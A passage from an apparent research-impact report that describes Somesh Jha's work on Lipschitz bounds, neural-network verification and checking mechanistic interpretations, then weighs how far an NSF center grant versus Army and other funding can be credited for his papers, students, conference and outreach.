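In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) developed a method that gives a tighter upper bound on how strongly a network's output can react to attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set amount. They worked mainly with ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input, and the pattern of on and off units determines how strongly the output reacts to a change. They looked for the strongest reaction over all patterns, including some that no input can produce, so the result is never smaller than the true maximum.

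A network with 256 hidden units has 2^256 on/off patterns, too many to try. The researchers proved that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. They therefore used semidefinite programming, which replaces each on/off choice with a vector to make the problem efficiently solvable. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the result is less than 1.783 times the exact maximum.

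They called their tool GeoLIP and tested it on small networks that classify MNIST digits:

| Network | Product of layers | LiPopt (earlier tool) | GeoLIP | Known lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 16 units | 579 | 259 | 185 | 175 (exact) |
| One hidden layer, 256 units | 2,697 | 1,012 | 425 | 307 |
| Eight layers, 64 units each | 82,370,000 | No result | 8,327 | 1,131 |

On the smallest network, GeoLIP came within 6% of the exact maximum. On the deepest, its bound was almost 10,000 times smaller than the product of the layers but still seven times the lower limit, which the researchers found by measuring the network's response at 200,000 random inputs. The guarantee of 1.783 does not apply to networks this deep.

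Semidefinite programs also need a lot of memory. LipSDP, a similar method for straight-line distances, ran out of memory on a small MNIST network even though the server had 528 GB. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues, including Jha, reduced the memory needed. They replaced the requirement that a certain matrix have no positive eigenvalues with a penalty that grows with the largest positive eigenvalue. They proved that, with a large enough penalty, the best solution gives the same bound. Ordinary gradient methods can then search for that solution on graphics processors.

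Their program, LipDiff, starts from the product of the layers and improves on it, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. For a CIFAR-10 network with 1.3 million parameters, it reduced the bound by 58%, from 35.45 to 14.82. This took 46 minutes and 60 GB of memory. When the program started from a random point instead, it reached only 1,732 on the same network. The researchers also reduced the bound for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, by 73%, but they had to split the network into parts and multiply the bounds for the parts, which brings back some of the looseness of the simple method.

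Lowering the bound by 58% makes each certificate 2.4 times larger but does not change the network. Brau and colleagues point out that certificates stay small unless training also moves the decision boundary away from the data. Many researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constants are at most 1 and train them to produce large margins. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended this approach to networks with about a billion parameters. On ImageNet, it improved on earlier certified models by 8% for changes of up to 1 and by 3% for changes of up to 36/255. The smaller limit is so strict that an attacker could use all of it by changing one color value in one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps.

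### The scale of neural-network verification

A Lipschitz certificate can be much smaller than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Complete verification avoids this problem by either proving that no adversarial example exists within a given distance *ε* of an input or finding one. For ReLU networks, complete verification is NP-complete, so the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

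An annual competition measures the progress of verification tools. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 sets of problems in the regular track and nine in an extended one, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, when the problems included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and a vision transformer, a newer design. These networks are far smaller than current large language models. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural-network verification as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

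A robustness problem in the competition typically concerns one image and one value of *ε*. The organizers allow up to six hours per set of problems, or an average of 3.6 minutes per problem in a set of 100. Verifying all 100 images does not prove that the model is robust on a new one, such as the next photograph from a car's camera.

Rounding creates another gap between the proof and the network. Many verification methods are based on exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so two programs can give slightly different outputs for the same network and input. Earlier competitions accepted adversarial examples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so the organizers could have to accept both one tool's proof that a network was robust and another tool's adversarial example against it. In 2026 the organizers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input, but Ladner and colleagues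 acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

### Checking explanations of a network

Jha's group has also applied formal methods to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithm a network has learned. Researchers usually test a proposed explanation with methods chosen for that case. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML in 2025) proposes a common standard adapted from abstract interpretation, a technique for analyzing a program through a simplified version of it.

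The analyst divides the network into steps and writes a readable program with the same number of steps. The analyst also supplies two translations. One turns the network's internal numbers into the program's symbols, and the other turns symbols back into numbers. Four axioms then require the program and the network to agree on all but a small share *ε* of inputs:

| | The internal results match | The network's final answer survives replacement |
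|---|---|---|
| **One step at a time** | Given the network's actual state, the program's next step produces the same symbols as the network's | Replacing one step of the network with the program's step does not change the answer |
| **All steps up to a given point** | Run from the start, the program and the network reach the same symbols | Replacing all the steps so far does not change the answer |

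The second row is necessary because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as half of them. To estimate *ε*, the analyst runs the comparisons on test inputs and counts the failures. This statistical estimate applies to inputs of the same kind and does not guarantee agreement on every input.

The researchers tested the axioms on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They had trained it to determine whether logical formulas such as "(*a* or *b*) and (*b* or not *c*)" can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and at most five variables, and the network was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first block processes the clauses and that 34 units in the second block check the formula against the 32 possible combinations of true and false values. If any of these units is strongly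 active, the network classifies the formula as one that can be true.

Checking this explanation against the axioms revealed a weakness. In its simplest version, each unit responds to formulas that are true under at least one of a fixed set of assignments. Replacing the network's steps up to that point with this version changed the final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, but the version misidentified which units were active on up to 31%. A more complicated version, using decision trees, reduced this to 18%. Testing only the final answers would not have revealed the problem, and the simpler version would have scored slightly better.

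The results also depend on the analyst's choices. When translating symbols back into numbers, the researchers had to set active units well above their usual threshold. Otherwise, when they used the decision trees, replacing the steps changed the answer on up to 25% of formulas. They also checked a published explanation of a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. The explanation passed with an *ε* of 0.03% when they treated internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the second step's numbers to one decimal place, the program and the network disagreed on essentially every input.

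Both networks were tiny and trained for a single task. Palumbo and colleagues consider the four axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient, and none of them measures whether a person can understand the program.

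## How far the results and their influence can be credited to the grants

The center did not fund the research that made Jha known in adversarial machine learning. His best-known papers on the subject appeared between November 2015 and February 2016, more than two and a half years before the center opened, and they credit the Army. The case for crediting NSF is stronger for some of his later work, but other funders often supported that work too.

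### What a funding statement can show

A paper can be linked to an NSF grant through its acknowledgments, where authors list the organizations that supported them, or through NSF's public repository, where grant-holders deposit papers and anyone can search by award number. Authors and grant-holders don't have to report in either place how much of the work a grant covered.

Raghuram and colleagues listed 12 grants for their paper on detecting anomalous inputs. The center award, two other NSF grants, an Air Force grant and an Army grant supported Jha. His three co-authors listed six more NSF grants and one from the Commerce Department. An equal division would give the center award a twelfth of the credit, but its real share could be much larger or smaller, because the award may have paid for months of Jha's time or for very little.

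Even an exact share would not show what would have happened without the award. Jha had four other grants to draw on for that paper, so he might have done the same work more slowly or with another agency's money. Economists sometimes estimate the effect of research funding by comparing applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost, but that method can't be used here because it requires many applicants and there was only one center.

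The table below lists the funders of eight papers. Jha co-wrote all of them except *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), which the center presented on its 2022 poster. The preprint of *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), by Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, has no acknowledgments.

| Paper | Date | Funders named |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency-map attack, Papernot and colleagues | Nov 2015 | Army Research Laboratory |
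| Defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues | Nov 2015 | Army Research Laboratory |
| Substitute-model attack, Papernot and colleagues | Feb 2016 | Army Research Laboratory, Army Research Office, Google (fellowship for Papernot) |
| Semantic adversarial learning, Dreossi and colleagues | 2018 | For Dreossi and Seshia only: NSF (grant 1646208), two Defense Department research programs, Berkeley Deep Drive |
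| *Robust Attribution Regularization* | 2019 | Include NSF (center award and formal-methods award) |
| Anomaly detector, Raghuram and colleagues | Jul 2020 | For Jha: NSF (center award, formal-methods award and one other), Air Force, Army Research Office. For the others: NSF (six grants), Commerce Department |
| *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* | Dec 2020 | None in the preprint |
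| *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (without Jha) | May 2021 | Army Research Laboratory, NSF (Penn State's center award) |

The table leaves out the later papers on transduction, Lipschitz bounds and mechanistic interpretability, so it cannot show what share of Jha's work the center supported.

### The early papers

The saliency-map and distillation papers name the Army Research Laboratory as their only funder and cite the same agreement, W911NF-13-2-0045. The "13" is the fiscal year, so the agreement was about five years old when the center opened. It paid for the Army's Cyber Security Collaborative Research Alliance, in which university researchers worked with the laboratory's scientists. One of those scientists, Ananthram Swami, co-wrote all three early papers. Papernot and colleagues also credited the Army Research Office, which funds university research, in the substitute-model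 paper.

So the Army did fund this work, but its share is no easier to measure than NSF's. The acknowledgments cover each paper as a whole and don't show whether any Army money reached Wisconsin.

None of the three papers names an NSF grant, although NSF was funding other work by Jha in those years. The best case for crediting NSF is that its older security grants, some of which Jha shared with McDaniel, may have strengthened the partnership behind the early papers. If so, those grants deserve some credit, but the center still deserves none.

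The papers may even have helped bring in the funding. When McDaniel's group applied for the center in October 2017, all three were public and other researchers were responding to them. That record probably helped the proposal.

The 2018 paper on semantic adversarial learning doesn't support a claim for Jha's grants either, because Dreossi and colleagues named funders for the two Berkeley authors but none for Jha. The omission may be an oversight, but it fits the history of the work. The search for dangerous errors in the emergency brake came from a 2017 paper by Dreossi, Seshia and Alexandre Donzé, which Jha did not co-write. His clearest influence on the method came much earlier, through his 2000 paper on model checking.

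### The results on the center's poster

McDaniel and colleagues chose three results to represent the center on their 2022 poster. Jha co-wrote two of them, the anomaly detector and the sample-complexity paper. These results can be credited to the grants with more confidence than the early papers can, because all three appeared while the center was running and its members presented them as its work.

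Only the anomaly detector has a documented link to Jha's own part of the center. NSF lists the published version of the sample-complexity paper under award 1804829, but Wisconsin's award is 1804648. Award 1804829 probably belongs to San Diego, where Chaudhuri leads the research, according to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. If so, center money supported the paper through her award, whether or not Jha's also contributed.

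The third result, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, credits both Penn State's part of the center and the Army Research Laboratory agreement that had supported the 2015 papers. The Army was therefore still helping to pay for this line of research nearly six years later, including a result that the center presented as its own.

A center may contribute most by bringing researchers together, which a list of grant numbers wouldn't show. There is some evidence of exchange in the Penn State paper, which cites a 2019 study by Chandrasekaran, Jha and others. That study found that images also obey rules that attacks tend to break, and that enforcing those rules makes models more robust. But Jha's partnerships with McDaniel and Chaudhuri predate the center. He had worked with McDaniel for years, and he and Chaudhuri presented a joint paper on adversarial examples at ICML in July 2018, three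 months before the center opened.

### Jha's other grants

Jha's group had other funding besides the center award. In addition to the Air Force and Army grants in the table, he leads a multi-university Defense Department award on security teams that combine people and bots. The acknowledgments of the anomaly-detection paper list grant numbers but not project titles, so they do not show whether the Defense Department award contributed.

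The Navy's $6.1 million award in 2017 is less connected to this research because it was for software containers, which package a program with the other files it needs to run, and had nothing to do with machine learning. The award was four to six times Wisconsin's share of the center, roughly estimated at $1.0–1.5 million, although the two sums may have supported different numbers of people. Ranking Jha's grants by size could easily lead a reader to credit the Navy with work it did not fund.

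A grant can also help indirectly. If one grant pays a student's salary, the professor can spend another on something else, and the resulting paper may list only the second. So it is possible to give a funder too little credit as well as too much.

### Influence on other researchers

Other researchers took up the early papers quickly. After seeing an early draft of the distillation paper, David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow tested a simpler method called label smoothing, which sets the label for the right class slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder evenly over the others. They found it partly resisted the fast gradient sign method. Papernot and colleagues then tried similar labels against their stronger saliency-map attack, which fooled the network trained with those labels 86% of the time and a distilled network less than 1% of the time.

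By January 2018, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) had given distillation a separate section "keeping in view its popularity". It classed distillation as gradient masking, a term from the substitute-model paper, and noted that Carlini and Wagner's attacks had reportedly defeated it. So before the center existed, the papers had already introduced a popular defense, a name for its weakness and a target for stronger attacks.

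This influence can be credited to the researchers who wrote the three early papers, including Jha. Each paper had five or six authors, and Papernot was first author of all three. The papers also relied on other people's ideas. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean had introduced distillation, and Karen Simonyan and colleagues had used saliency maps to show which pixels matter to a classifier. Nedim Šrndić and a colleague had already trained a substitute model to find inputs that evade a classifier.

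The substitute-model attack was new mainly because it needed so little from the target. Šrndić's method required labeled data, which is expensive to collect. Tramèr and colleagues had recovered the 2,225 parameters of a small network with 108,200 queries. Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 queries to train substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters, though these substitutes matched their targets less closely.

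Later researchers, including Jha's own group, moved on to stronger attacks. In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues wrote that Carlini and Wagner's attack was widely believed to be among the most powerful. When Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector in 2020, they used that attack, two others from outside the group and a new one of their own, but not the saliency-map attack.

Citation counts are a poor way to separate these contributions. Citations of the early papers are for work that the center could not have paid for. Counts also give equal weight to a researcher who adopts distillation and one who breaks it, and they include citations from the authors' own later papers. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, which Jha co-wrote, cites all three.

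GMSA, the attack on transductive defenses, has the most direct claim to influence among the later work, because any new defense of that kind now has to withstand it. Jha's group published it while the center award was running, so it is plausible that the grant contributed, but the timing alone does not establish that it did.

The center also joined a field that was already growing fast. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* describes a "burst" of research in 2017 and 2018, covering attacks on commercial services, corrupted training data, detectors and provable defenses. Most of that period came before October 2018. Much of the later interest in these subjects would probably have developed without the center.

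### The conference

The center has a clearer claim to the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. The grant's abstract, as HigherGov reproduces it, included a promise of an annual conference, and McDaniel and colleagues later listed the 2023 meeting among the center's broader impacts. This is reasonable evidence that the grant helped start the conference.

The poster is still the center's own account, written the year before the meeting. It doesn't specify whether the center supplied money, organizers or only the original plan. It also doesn't give Jha a particular role, so the evidence points to the center as a whole. A conference also depends on the wider field, since researchers elsewhere submit and review the papers.

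### Students

MadS&P, the computer security and privacy group at Wisconsin, lists 13 people who earned doctorates between 2022 and 2025:

| Destination | Number | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professorships | 4 | Virginia Tech, Edinburgh, Michigan, Illinois |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 4 | Google, Google DeepMind |
| Other companies | 3 | Uber, Visa Research, ALL3D |
| Not listed | 2 | – |

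These are good results for a research group, but the list covers students of several professors and doesn't name their advisers, so it would be wrong to count all 13 as Jha's students, let alone credit them to his NSF awards.

Two of them have a clear research connection to Jha. Varun Chandrasekaran, who went to Illinois, co-wrote the anomaly detector paper, and Jiefeng Chen, who went to Google, was first author of the 2021 paper on transduction. Co-authorship is evidence that they worked with Jha, but not that his grant paid them. The acknowledgments in Chandrasekaran's paper list the center award under Jha's name and attribute Chandrasekaran's support to other NSF grants and the Commerce Department. Those sources supported him only in part, so the center could also have paid for some of his time.

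### Government and schools

The center's work with government is easier to trace to the grant, because its members reported it as a center activity. McDaniel and colleagues listed three items:

- a 2020 document on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity for NITRD, the program that coordinates US government research on computing
- a 2020 policy briefing on deepfakes and disinformation
- a 2021 document on cybersecurity and machine learning for NSF and the German Research Foundation

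On a separate slide, McDaniel and colleagues described the NITRD and NSF documents as products of policy workshops. They also counted more than 50 publications and 65 keynotes and distinguished lectures across the center. These figures measure activity and are not evidence that an agency changed a rule or a spending decision. Two of the three items went to bodies that fund or coordinate research rather than regulate it. Because NSF funded the center, the 2021 document is weak evidence that the work had influence beyond its funder.

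The school programs included a week of training for middle and high school teachers in 2019, Girls Who Code sessions in 2021 and 2022, and AI4ALL, a program for high school students from underrepresented groups in San Francisco, in 2020 and 2021. The center also hosted five undergraduate researchers at Penn State, eight at Virginia and at least one at San Diego or Stanford. It had promised a free online course in the abstract, but neither the poster nor the slide lists one among its activities.

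The poster's count of undergraduate researchers doesn't include Wisconsin. The only school work it credits to Wisconsin is the summer camps, which it credits to all the universities. The evidence therefore supports the center's claim to have done educational work, but gives little reason to credit Jha or Wisconsin's share of the money in particular.
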